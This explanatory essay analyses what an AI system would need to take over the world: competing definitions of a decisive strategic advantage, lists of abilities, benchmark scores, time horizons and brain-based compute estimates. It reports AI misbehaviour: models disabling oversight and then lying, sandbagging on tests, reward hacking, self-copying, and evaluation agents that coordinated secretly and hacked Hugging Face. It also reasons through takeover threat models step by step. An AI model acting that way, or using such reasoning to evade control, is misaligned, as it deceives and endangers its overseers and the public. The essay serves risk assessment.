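# What an AI system would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether estimates of it are too low

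## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what counts as a requirement for one?

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead over everyone else large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considered what would happen if one project built a superintelligence well before its rivals. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The holder could be a government or company that controls such a system, or the system itself, pursuing its own goals. The result in the last case is usually called a takeover, in which one AI system, or several acting together, seizes control of the world from humans, whether or not humans survive.

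The idea of a decisive strategic advantage predates the term, and Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces it to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and that this could continue until humans were far behind. He called this the intelligence explosion. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, later warned that the explosion might take days or even hours. Policy writers have since taken up the idea. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise its opponents' defences with little effort and then keep its position.

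Researchers have estimated the computing power, AI workers, factories and months of lead that an actor would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Each estimate means little unless the reader knows which outcome it is for, because writers use "decisive strategic advantage" to describe several different outcomes.

### Three definitions

Bostrom defines an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can therefore have a DSA without ever using it. Grace (2014) makes this distinction in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, by splitting Bostrom's question into whether a project will attain a DSA and whether it will then use the advantage to form a singleton.

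The word singleton comes from an earlier essay, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), which defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Its members may pursue quite different aims, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. In Bostrom's account, an agency with a large enough technological lead can create a singleton by using its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that bear on its security. He added that, with good enough surveillance, a singleton might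 last forever.

Pimpale finds this too broad for judging particular weapons and strategies. His working definition is that an actor has a DSA if it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while continuing to develop its own. He reasons that an actor that can do this permanently will eventually dominate the world, even if it controls little else at first. An enforceable treaty that gave a few countries joint control of AI development and heavily punished defectors would count, even without any fighting.

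The clause about will is the larger departure from Bostrom. The early Cold War, which Pimpale treats as a close analogue, illustrates it. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. In Pimpale's view, an option an actor would never take can hardly count as a DSA. The same weapon may therefore give a DSA to one actor but not to another. A terrorist group might accept using a pathogen that killed 99% of people and spared a chosen few, but no democratic government could use it.

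Including will in the definition mixes two questions about an AI system that need different evidence. What the system could do depends on its abilities and resources, and what it would choose to do depends on its goals. Under Bostrom's definition, an estimate of the system's power doesn't change with opinions about its motives. Motives still matter when interpreting the historical record. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being "merely much more powerful" than an opponent is not enough to subjugate it. The United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Even industrial states have not been able to impose their will by morally acceptable means on the few dozen or few hundred people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who live with Stone Age technology.

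The argument depends mostly on that qualification about what is morally acceptable. A modern state could kill everyone on North Sentinel in an afternoon but does not want to. These cases show how much power a morally restrained actor needs, and an AI without such restraints would need less. Mateusz allows for this, since he thinks an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation yet be no use to a country that wanted to reorder the world reliably and with tolerable consequences.

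*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI, uses the most demanding of the three definitions, which it credits to a forthcoming manuscript by Coates. The holder must be able to get its way "across all levers of power", and its dominance must last indefinitely. A country with an unbeatable army that still depended on others for food or chips would presumably not qualify. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can meet this definition, partly because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to something short of disaster. They also suggest that rivals might expect an American DSA to be only temporary, although their definition rules out a temporary DSA.

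### Catastrophe, temporary control, lasting control, extinction

Much of the disagreement about what an AI would need comes from people having different outcomes in mind. What it would need varies greatly with the outcome. Suppose, for example, that an AI system has the design for a lethal engineered pathogen.

To cause a catastrophe with a pathogen, an AI system needs a design that works, someone or something to make the pathogen, and a way to release it. Some writers on global risk set the threshold for a catastrophe at ten million deaths. The system does not need to survive, since an attack that brought down the power grid and the AI with it would still be a catastrophe, though it would not give the AI a decisive strategic advantage.

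For temporary control, the pathogen has to work as a threat. The system must convince governments that it has the pathogen and will use it, and must keep its own hardware out of their reach while they comply. It may also need a vaccine to offer in exchange for obedience. This might be enough to secure a few weeks of compliance.

Lasting control requires more than a threat. Governments under such a threat would start work on vaccines, hidden laboratories and rival AI systems, and the first system would have to find and stop all of it, year after year. It would also need a constant supply of electricity and spare parts, either from people who obey it or from machines that replace them. Both a singleton in Bostrom's sense and a DSA as Patell and Guest define it require this lasting control. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* argues more generally that domination may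 be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, because the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

Whether causing extinction would require even more depends on the order of events, which was the subject of a dispute in 2025. It appears to require more because the pathogen would have to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and in sealed bunkers. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had studied three ways AI might contribute to human extinction: nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering. The Sociable (2025) reported RAND's conclusion that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, though it could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American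 article by a RAND scientist, told general readers that, as a matter of simple mathematics, extinction "wouldn't be that easy".

A rebuttal from Existential Risk Observatory, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, starts by assuming that an AI already has permanent control. It argues that killing off the population would then be easy, as past genocides carried out with simple tools have shown, and that the AI would have no reason to hurry. RAND and the Observatory can both be right, because RAND was estimating the difficulty of extinction while people are still resisting, and the Observatory was estimating it after resistance has ended. The Observatory's argument implies that extinction would be easy for a system that already has a DSA, but not that a DSA is any easier to get.

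### Why no single number can state the requirement

Even for a fixed outcome, an AI system needs a combination of certain abilities (Bostrom's list includes hacking and persuasion), enough copies of itself to do the work, physical resources, and time before anyone stops it. How much it needs of each depends on the strength of the opposition. Pimpale considers several of these separately when he explains how to assess a route to a DSA. He asks which actors could take the route, what materials they would need, and how long they would have to keep hold of the AI. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, a bioweapon requires a laboratory, and a cyberweapon requires only a computer. A rogue employee might have the AI for a few hours, and the leaders of a military coup might have it for a few days.

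More of one input can often make up for less of another. In a note that Grace published with her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Its work would then be equivalent to ten trillion dollars of ordinary effort, which Christiano described as still a modest fraction of total output. A 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred billion dollars would need about a 100-fold gain.

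A reader of the note objected that the figure was too high, arguing that a project need not outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and that it could steal instead of producing. Christiano replied that theft helps only a system that is better at theft than everyone else, and that an economically dominant firm is more likely to lose its assets to force than to rob the world without serious repercussions. He conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well against a world as unprepared as it was in 2014. So the size of the multiplier depends on whom the team has to beat, how prepared they are, and the date. The EA Forum entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

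Copies can stand in for time, but only up to a point. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapons programme takes a million person-years of thinking, plus six months of waiting that nobody can shorten while cells grow or concrete sets. Let *N* be the number of AI copies at work, each matching one skilled person at normal speed (a "human-equivalent"). If the thinking divides evenly among them, the programme takes

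*T* = 0.5 + 1,000,000 / *N* years.

A million copies finish in eighteen months, ten million in about seven, and a hundred million in just over six. Beyond that, more thinking saves almost no time, and to finish much sooner the system would have to find a programme with less waiting. A claim such as "a million copies would be enough" is therefore incomplete unless its author also states how long the copies have, what equipment they can use and who is trying to stop them.

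### What makes an estimate too low

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. Electricity, for example, is necessary for an AI takeover but nowhere near sufficient.

Pimpale lists routes to a DSA that he thinks might each be enough alone, including a strike that destroys an enemy's nuclear forces, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, industrial capture, social engineering and cyberweapons. If any one of them would be enough, then none is necessary, and a DSA requires only what the least demanding workable route requires. Showing that drone swarms would need an additional capability therefore raises the requirements for that route only. Pimpale's list ends with "unknown unknowns", routes that nobody has thought of yet, which could lower the overall requirement but not raise it.

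A requirement that could be met in principle may be out of reach in practice. Mateusz separates the thesis that an AI technology capable of giving a superpower a DSA is possible at all from the thesis that the United States could get it in present circumstances, soon enough to justify the investment. Someone can consistently accept the first and reject the second. An accurate estimate of what a DSA takes would help settle both.

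An estimate of the requirement can come out too low in three ways. The first is to treat a necessary condition as sufficient. In Grace's example, all the copies of an AI program could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control them and they do not act as a unit. An estimate that gave only a threshold for total capability would then be too low, even if the threshold were accurate, because it would leave out the need for the copies to act together.

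The author may also omit an input. If we leave the six months of waiting out of the weapons programme above, a hundred million copies appear to finish in under four days. According to Pimpale's summary, critics of the DSA idea mostly object to omissions like this. They say that a new weapon takes energy and physical experiments as well as intelligence, that an army has to integrate it with everything else it uses, that it may not work in the field, and that the victim may still be able to retaliate.

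The third mistake is to list every input but give one of them the wrong value. This distorts an estimate most when the input has a wide range of plausible values, as computing power often does for AI. Each of the three mistakes has a counterpart that makes an estimate too high, such as including an input that the system could do without.

### Computing power in plain terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of operations a computer does each second, so FLOP relates to FLOP/s as kilometres do to kilometres per hour. Training compute is the total number of operations used to create a model, measured in FLOP. Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to run one copy of the finished model, measured in FLOP/s. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10¹⁷ is two orders of magnitude, or a hundred times,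 more than 10¹⁵.

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (close to the rated speed of the H100, an AI chip Nvidia launched in 2022), can do 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total. At full speed, it would take 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, to train a model that requires 10²⁷ FLOP, though real training runs fall well short of full speed. When training ends, the same chips can run copies of the model.

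Suppose the model is a human-level AI, one that can do almost any intellectual task a skilled person can do from a computer. The data centre can run 100,000 copies if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten million if each needs 10¹³, and one thousand if each needs 10¹⁷. Ten million copies would finish the imaginary weapons programme in about seven months, while one thousand would take about a thousand years.

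## Which abilities would an AI system need, and how many have tests shown?

Running ten million copies of a model would not help an AI system take over if the model were bad at the work a takeover involves. Researchers have drawn up several lists of the abilities it would need. The lists overlap less than one might expect, partly because the researchers had different outcomes in mind. They also differ on whether a system would need every ability listed or only one.

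### What the lists contain

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked which skills would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. He called them superpowers and named six. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a guide to that chapter from the same reading group as Grace's notes, pairs each with its use:

- Intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- Strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
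- Social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support
- Hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escape
- Technology research, for inventing weapons, ways of watching people and spacecraft
- Economic productivity, for earning whatever the takeover will cost

By Bostrom's definition, a system has a given superpower only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. A program that hacks better than any living person would still lack the hacking superpower if the world's security engineers, working together and using their own AI tools, could keep it out.

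The threshold is high in large part because an AI system would face opponents. Bostrom also described a lower one, the "wise singleton sustainability threshold", for an agent that has no opponents, never works against itself, and is patient and careful about existential risks. The agent meets this threshold if its abilities would eventually let it take over much of the accessible universe. Ordinary human intelligence appears to be enough.

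The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, has a more recent list of seven abilities relevant to loss of control. Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people could regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. The abilities are agentic ability (making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks and using tools), theory of mind (working out what people believe and want), situational awareness (using information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that a test is under way), deception, persuasion, evading oversight, and autonomous replication (which includes making and maintaining copies of itself). Bengio and colleagues call the list incomplete and report that experts disagree about which combination of abilities loss of control would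 require, and at what level.

Most of these abilities help a system escape and stay free. None is specifically for producing weapons or income, unlike two of the abilities Bostrom lists, technology research and economic productivity. A system with all seven might be impossible to switch off but have no way to defeat an army, so it could escape human control and still be far from a DSA.

TakeOverBench, a website that two advocacy groups launched in January 2026, tries to connect abilities with measurements. The groups, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, took their list of abilities from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. They matched these abilities to public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, then wrote takeover scenarios and linked each one to the abilities it would require. The launch post, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*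 (Otto, 2026), lists nine abilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Five of these have a close match in the table by Bengio and colleagues. The other four resemble Bostrom's hacking, strategising, technology research and intelligence amplification. Bostrom's economic productivity appears only as part of self-proliferation, which on TakeOverBench includes earning revenue.

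*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) starts from human extinction and works backwards. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to refute their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They judged that even launching all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team found pandemics and extreme, deliberate global warming to be plausible extinction threats, but only if an AI could overcome major obstacles, such as international monitors and communities that isolate themselves.

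The team drew four requirements from these scenarios. The AI must have extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed, and keep operating without human support. The RAND list is shorter than the others but covers more kinds of requirement. Only persuasion is an ability in the sense of the other lists. The objective is a motive, control of physical systems depends on access as well as skill, and survival without people depends largely on machinery.

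### All of the abilities, or any one of them

A list of abilities sets no bar until someone states how the items combine. Suppose a list has *k* abilities, and let *tᵢ* be the date on which AI systems become good enough at ability *i*. If a takeover needs all of them, the last to arrive sets the date. If any one is enough, the first to arrive sets it:

*t*(all) = max(*t*₁, …, *tₖ*)

*t*(any) = min(*t*₁, …, *tₖ*)

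Needing every ability on a list can be much more demanding than needing any one of them. If six abilities each have a 50% chance of arriving by a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance that all six have arrived is 1 in 64, and the chance that at least one has is 63 in 64. Real abilities are not independent, because the same training tends to improve several together. This narrows the gap, but it would vanish only if all six arrived at once. Adding an alternative can only lower the bar, as with Pimpale's routes, and adding a requirement can only raise it.

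Vermeer's team thinks an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four requirements on the RAND list, though he finds it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally. Meeting one requirement can make another less important. A system that could maintain itself with its own machines would need less human help, though it might still have to hide from everyone else. The list is also specific to extinction. An AI with the goal of ruling people would not need the objective of killing them, and it could make people do its maintenance.

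Bostrom's six abilities work more like alternatives, because he argued that an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to produce others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build itself social skills. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* gave other examples. An AI that was very good at manipulating people could get human researchers to improve it. An AI that was good at hacking or trading could raise the money to pay them, if it had roughly human social skills, and one that was good at inventing could earn income from its inventions if it had a basic grasp of business.

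Each conversion takes time and depends on how other people react. In the same discussion, one reader worried that an AI that was only good at trading shares might collect trillions of dollars and use them to fund research into more general AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let a single actor dominate them to that extent. Money is only useful to an AI while other people honour it, so a superpower in finance could become worthless once people noticed it. Intelligence amplification is less vulnerable to this, because much of the work can happen inside a data centre without outside cooperation.

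TakeOverBench mixes the two rules. TakeOverBench has four scenarios, and each has its own list of abilities. Takeover with weapons of mass destruction needs seven, takeover by persuasion needs six, and collusion among AIs in powerful positions needs three. Takeover by self-improvement needs only one, AI development. Within a scenario every ability is necessary, but the scenarios are alternatives to one another. So the date to look for is

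*t* = the minimum, over all routes, of the maximum *tᵢ* on that route.

If the self-improvement route works, the list for weapons of mass destruction affects the overall requirement only if all seven of its abilities arrive before the one ability on the self-improvement list. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on the one-item list, which seems to be more than that list can support. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* claims that such a takeover becomes possible once AIs have the abilities listed there. But it also describes repeated self-improvement leading to autonomy, resources and influence, so the system still needs those things and acquires them later. TakeOverBench lists what an AI must have at the start of this route, whereas RAND lists what it must have by the end. The one-item list and the four-item list can therefore both be right, but a reader who takes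 the short one as everything a takeover requires will underestimate the requirement.

Even an AI system with a complete set of mental abilities might not gain power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to Bostrom's argument that a comparatively small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis pointed out that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to us as we are to mice, but Davis asked whether it might instead be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

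In response, some readers of the guide credited human dominance to sharing and accumulating knowledge, since people 20,000 years ago had few of the capabilities that people have now. Others replied that Stone Age people had still spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did. If accumulated knowledge explains human dominance, an AI starts with an advantage because it learns from what humans have already written down. Communication among copies of the AI would also be more important than any of the lists suggest.

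### Benchmark scores

Tests and incidents have turned up some version of nearly every mental ability on these lists. None has come close to showing a superpower in Bostrom's sense. TakeOverBench is the most convenient place to see the scores together, and this is how TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page stood in the spring of 2026:

| Ability | Benchmark | Best score | Model | Months since last update |
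|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| Chemical weapons development | ChemBench | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 4 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 |
| Cyber-offence | CyBench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
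| Biological weapons development | Virology Capability Test | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | GPT-5 | 7 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR time horizon | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |

Developers have since replaced every model in the table with stronger ones, so the scores show what older systems could do. Deception has no benchmark, and some of the other benchmarks only loosely match the abilities they are paired with. ForecastBench, for example, tests how well a model predicts events. That skill is useful to a political strategist, but it is very different from gaining influence over people who are seeking influence themselves.

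A score of 100% also doesn't mean that a takeover is possible. Otto acknowledges that nobody knows at what level of ability a takeover could occur, that the scenarios have had little scientific study, and that even if researchers agreed on a danger level, existing benchmarks might not be able to detect it.

### Working for long periods without help

The planning score depends heavily on the choice of scale. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. TakeOverBench divides this horizon by a reference length to get a percentage. The reference length was eight hours at launch, but Thomas Kwa, who works on METR's measurements, commented on Otto's post that METR did not consider eight hours enough autonomy for a takeover and was using 40 hours as a working lower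 bound. The site changed its reference length to 40 hours within a week. The 12% in the table corresponds to a horizon of 4.8 hours, which would have been 60% on the old scale.

When another reader pressed him, Kwa described the 40 hours more cautiously, as an initial guess at a warning threshold. He did not know the exact reasoning behind the figure, but he compared the task to starting a company. People can hardly start a viable one with a plan that takes only a week of work. For an AI with a 40-hour horizon to do something equivalent while continuously avoiding detection, it would have to exploit advantages that people lack and overcome many of the weaknesses AI systems had at the time, such as poor performance against adversaries and in groups.

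It is unknown whether the best models have now reached 40 hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail at, and it has too few of these for the most capable models.

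A rough extrapolation suggests that the best models would cross 40 hours somewhere between July 2026 and January 2027, depending on how fast horizons grew after March 2026. Going from 16 to 40 hours takes about 1.3 doublings. Bengio and colleagues give an average doubling time of seven months since 2019, and METR's January figures give 89 days since 2024. The crossing could have come earlier, because 16 hours was only the lower bound for Mythos Preview's horizon.

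A model's time horizon is also set at the task length where it fails half the time. At the beginning of 2026, when the best horizons were already several hours, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. An AI system trying to stay hidden from the people who run it probably couldn't fail half the time without being noticed, unless its failures looked like ordinary software faults.

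### Copying itself, hiding and persuading

The best public evidence on self-replication is old. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on tasks a model would need to complete to copy itself and keep the copies running. Bengio and colleagues report that both models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, and that their results on the rest varied more. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably get through some of the key steps, such as cloud providers' identity checks. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to new servers when it had the chance. Otto complained in January that nobody had run RepliBench, the benchmark for this ability, for almost a year. Results from early 2025 models are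 weak evidence about whether models from late 2026 can replicate themselves.

Some AI models have shown deception and evaded oversight in tests. When researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements when the researchers confronted them. Other models scored worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues describe these as simple examples. Models that behaved this way usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

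These findings also affect how much anyone can trust the other tests. Models now regularly recognise that they are being tested. A model that deliberately underperforms will look less capable than it is, while one that exploits a loophole in the scoring (reward hacking) can look more capable. Bengio and colleagues add that training against such behaviour can instead teach a model to evade monitoring.

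The newest persuasion results are much stronger than the MakeMeSay score in TakeOverBench's table. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The RAND requirement is different, since the AI's helpers must keep concealing a plot against humanity. A donor gives a little money once, whereas an accomplice may have months to change their mind and call the police. However, an AI might never tell its helpers about the plot, which would leave them little to reconsider.

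For biological weapons, the evidence is mostly about knowledge. The Virology Capability Test measures expertise through questions, not laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. These safeguards were a precaution and do not show that novices could succeed with the models' help or that an AI could do the laboratory work without people.

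AI development deserves more attention than its single row in the table, because it is the only ability that TakeOverBench's self-improvement route needs at the start. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The increase is hard to dismiss even if those ratings were much too high. But Claude did the work for the company that owns its hardware, so the figure doesn't show whether an AI could do such research in secret.

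### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 provided evidence that had not come from any planned test. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

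METR published its investigation of the agents in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

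*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American policy institute CSIS, treats the Hugging Face incident as an early case of dangerous capability and loss of control multiplying each other's risk. Either can occur without the other, since a model that follows instructions can help a criminal and one that ignores them may be too weak to do damage. In this incident, the agents were capable enough to get into a real company's systems and did so without permission.

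The incident is relevant to the requirements because copies of an AI have to coordinate to gain a DSA, as Grace's example showed. None of the four lists has a separate item for acting as a unit. Bengio and colleagues come closest by listing delegation. TakeOverBench includes a collusion scenario, but it concerns AIs that already hold powerful positions. The OpenAI agents held no such positions, and they found one another and organised despite arrangements meant to keep them apart. Anyone whose estimate treats coordination among copies as a serious extra hurdle now needs to explain why it would be harder in a takeover than it was in this incident.

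There are reasons to think it would be. About 500 of the agents did not take part in the attack, and in a conspiracy any of them might alert a human. The agents' common aim was also modest, because all of them faced the same evaluation and could benefit from knowing how it worked. They did not have to agree on how to run the world or trust one another for years. The attack was also discovered quickly. The victim went public within three days of its end, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A system that needed months of secret preparation would have to hide much better. Still, OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began, which is a long time for a system that works at computer speed.

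In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not use several of the relevant abilities together over extended periods in real environments. Five months later, in July, agents combined hacking, communication and evasion of their restrictions against a real target. This does not overturn the judgement as it applies to months of independent operation.

### From a bounded test to the rest of the world

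A bounded test has a fixed task, an end point and a scoring rule. The examiner usually supplies things the system would otherwise have to get for itself. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a system's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do: how critical the systems it works with are, what resources and channels it can access, and what it is permitted to do. A test of hacking skill typically begins with a computer, a connection and a target already in place. Success is good evidence that the system can do that work under those conditions, but weaker evidence that it could have arranged those conditions itself.

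A takeover would also consist of many steps. Its overall probability is a product,

*P* = *P*(*s*₁) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *P*(*sₙ* | *s*₁, …, *sₙ*₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. A test estimates one of these factors at most, and it does so in a setting where the earlier steps have not already put anyone on guard. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, the system completes each with 99% reliability, and any failure exposes it. The plan then works about 37% of the time. If the system can repeat each failed step once without anyone noticing, its reliability per step rises to 99.99% and the plan works 99% of the time. The same skill gives very different results depending on whether mistakes are fatal, and in most tests they cost nothing.

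Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint from October, apply similar reasoning to extinction. A dangerous process has to produce real effects, those effects have to spread, attempts to intervene have to fail, and then attempts to survive and recover have to fail as well. They argue that each transition needs its own evidence, so that exceptional performance on a mental task is not mistaken for proof of the whole sequence. They also express the contest between AI and its overseers as a gap,

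*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*),

where *C*_AI stands for what AI systems can do that matters and *C*_control for people's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, which makes the formula a way of organising questions and no more. It does make clear that testing a model bears on only one of the two terms. A model's score can stay the same while the danger grows because its owner has given it more access, or shrinks because defenders have repaired the weaknesses it relied on.

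A poor test result is not reassuring, because a system may be holding back, the examiners may have given it worse tools than an escaped copy would find, or the test may cover a route it would never choose. The 1,200 agents were being evaluated on their hacking skills, and the skill that most surprised people was one the evaluation had been set up to stop them from using. A more realistic test of the abilities needed for a takeover would have to run for months, let the system look for its own resources, and set it against people who knew it was there and were trying to stop it. The attack at Hugging Face was more limited, lasting three days against one company.

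## How much computing power does one human-level mind need?

The imaginary data centre described earlier could run from a thousand to ten million copies of a human-level AI, depending on how much computing power each copy needed. Published estimates of the computing power for a single mind also differ by a factor of about ten thousand. Most start from the human brain, because it is the only known example of human-level intelligence. They cover one mind working at about human speed, not the computing power needed for a takeover.

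### Counting signals in the brain

The usual calculation multiplies three numbers:

*R* = *S* × *f* × *c*

Here *S* is the number of synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals; *f* is the average number of signals, or spikes, that pass through each synapse per second; and *c* is the number of arithmetic operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and *f* is 0.1 to 1, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes pass through its synapses each second. If each spike takes one operation to reproduce, a computer needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to match the brain.

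These values come from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI. He adapted them from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who allowed for up to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1 to 100 operations per spike. Carlsmith's upper values give 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes thinks the higher synapse count came partly from treating all nerve cells like the large, heavily connected ones in the cortex. He chose one operation per spike because some of what synapses appear to do is simple logic, which might take less than one operation.

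Counting signals at synapses makes sense only if most of the brain's computation happens there. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned Carlsmith's report, that he thought this was the most likely hypothesis.

Even so, imitating what nerve cells do may take much more computing power than getting the same results another way. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can do thousands of times more work by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate its circuits perfectly struggled to do so in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations that played the same games had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would therefore cut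 the brain estimate by perhaps a factor of 100, though he admits that he offers no justification for that number, and he treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very cautious upper bound.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a PC with this card could run a human-level AI at human speed. By human-level he meant as good at doing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann, a much higher standard than most forecasters use. He also assumed that engineers had already spent about three years making the program more efficient, so the first such AI might need far more computing power.

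At the time, the median of 108 predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound, even though the AI in question had to pass a less demanding test. Byrnes guessed that the forecasters were picturing a much bigger language model and no important new ideas.

### Why a graphics card might not be enough

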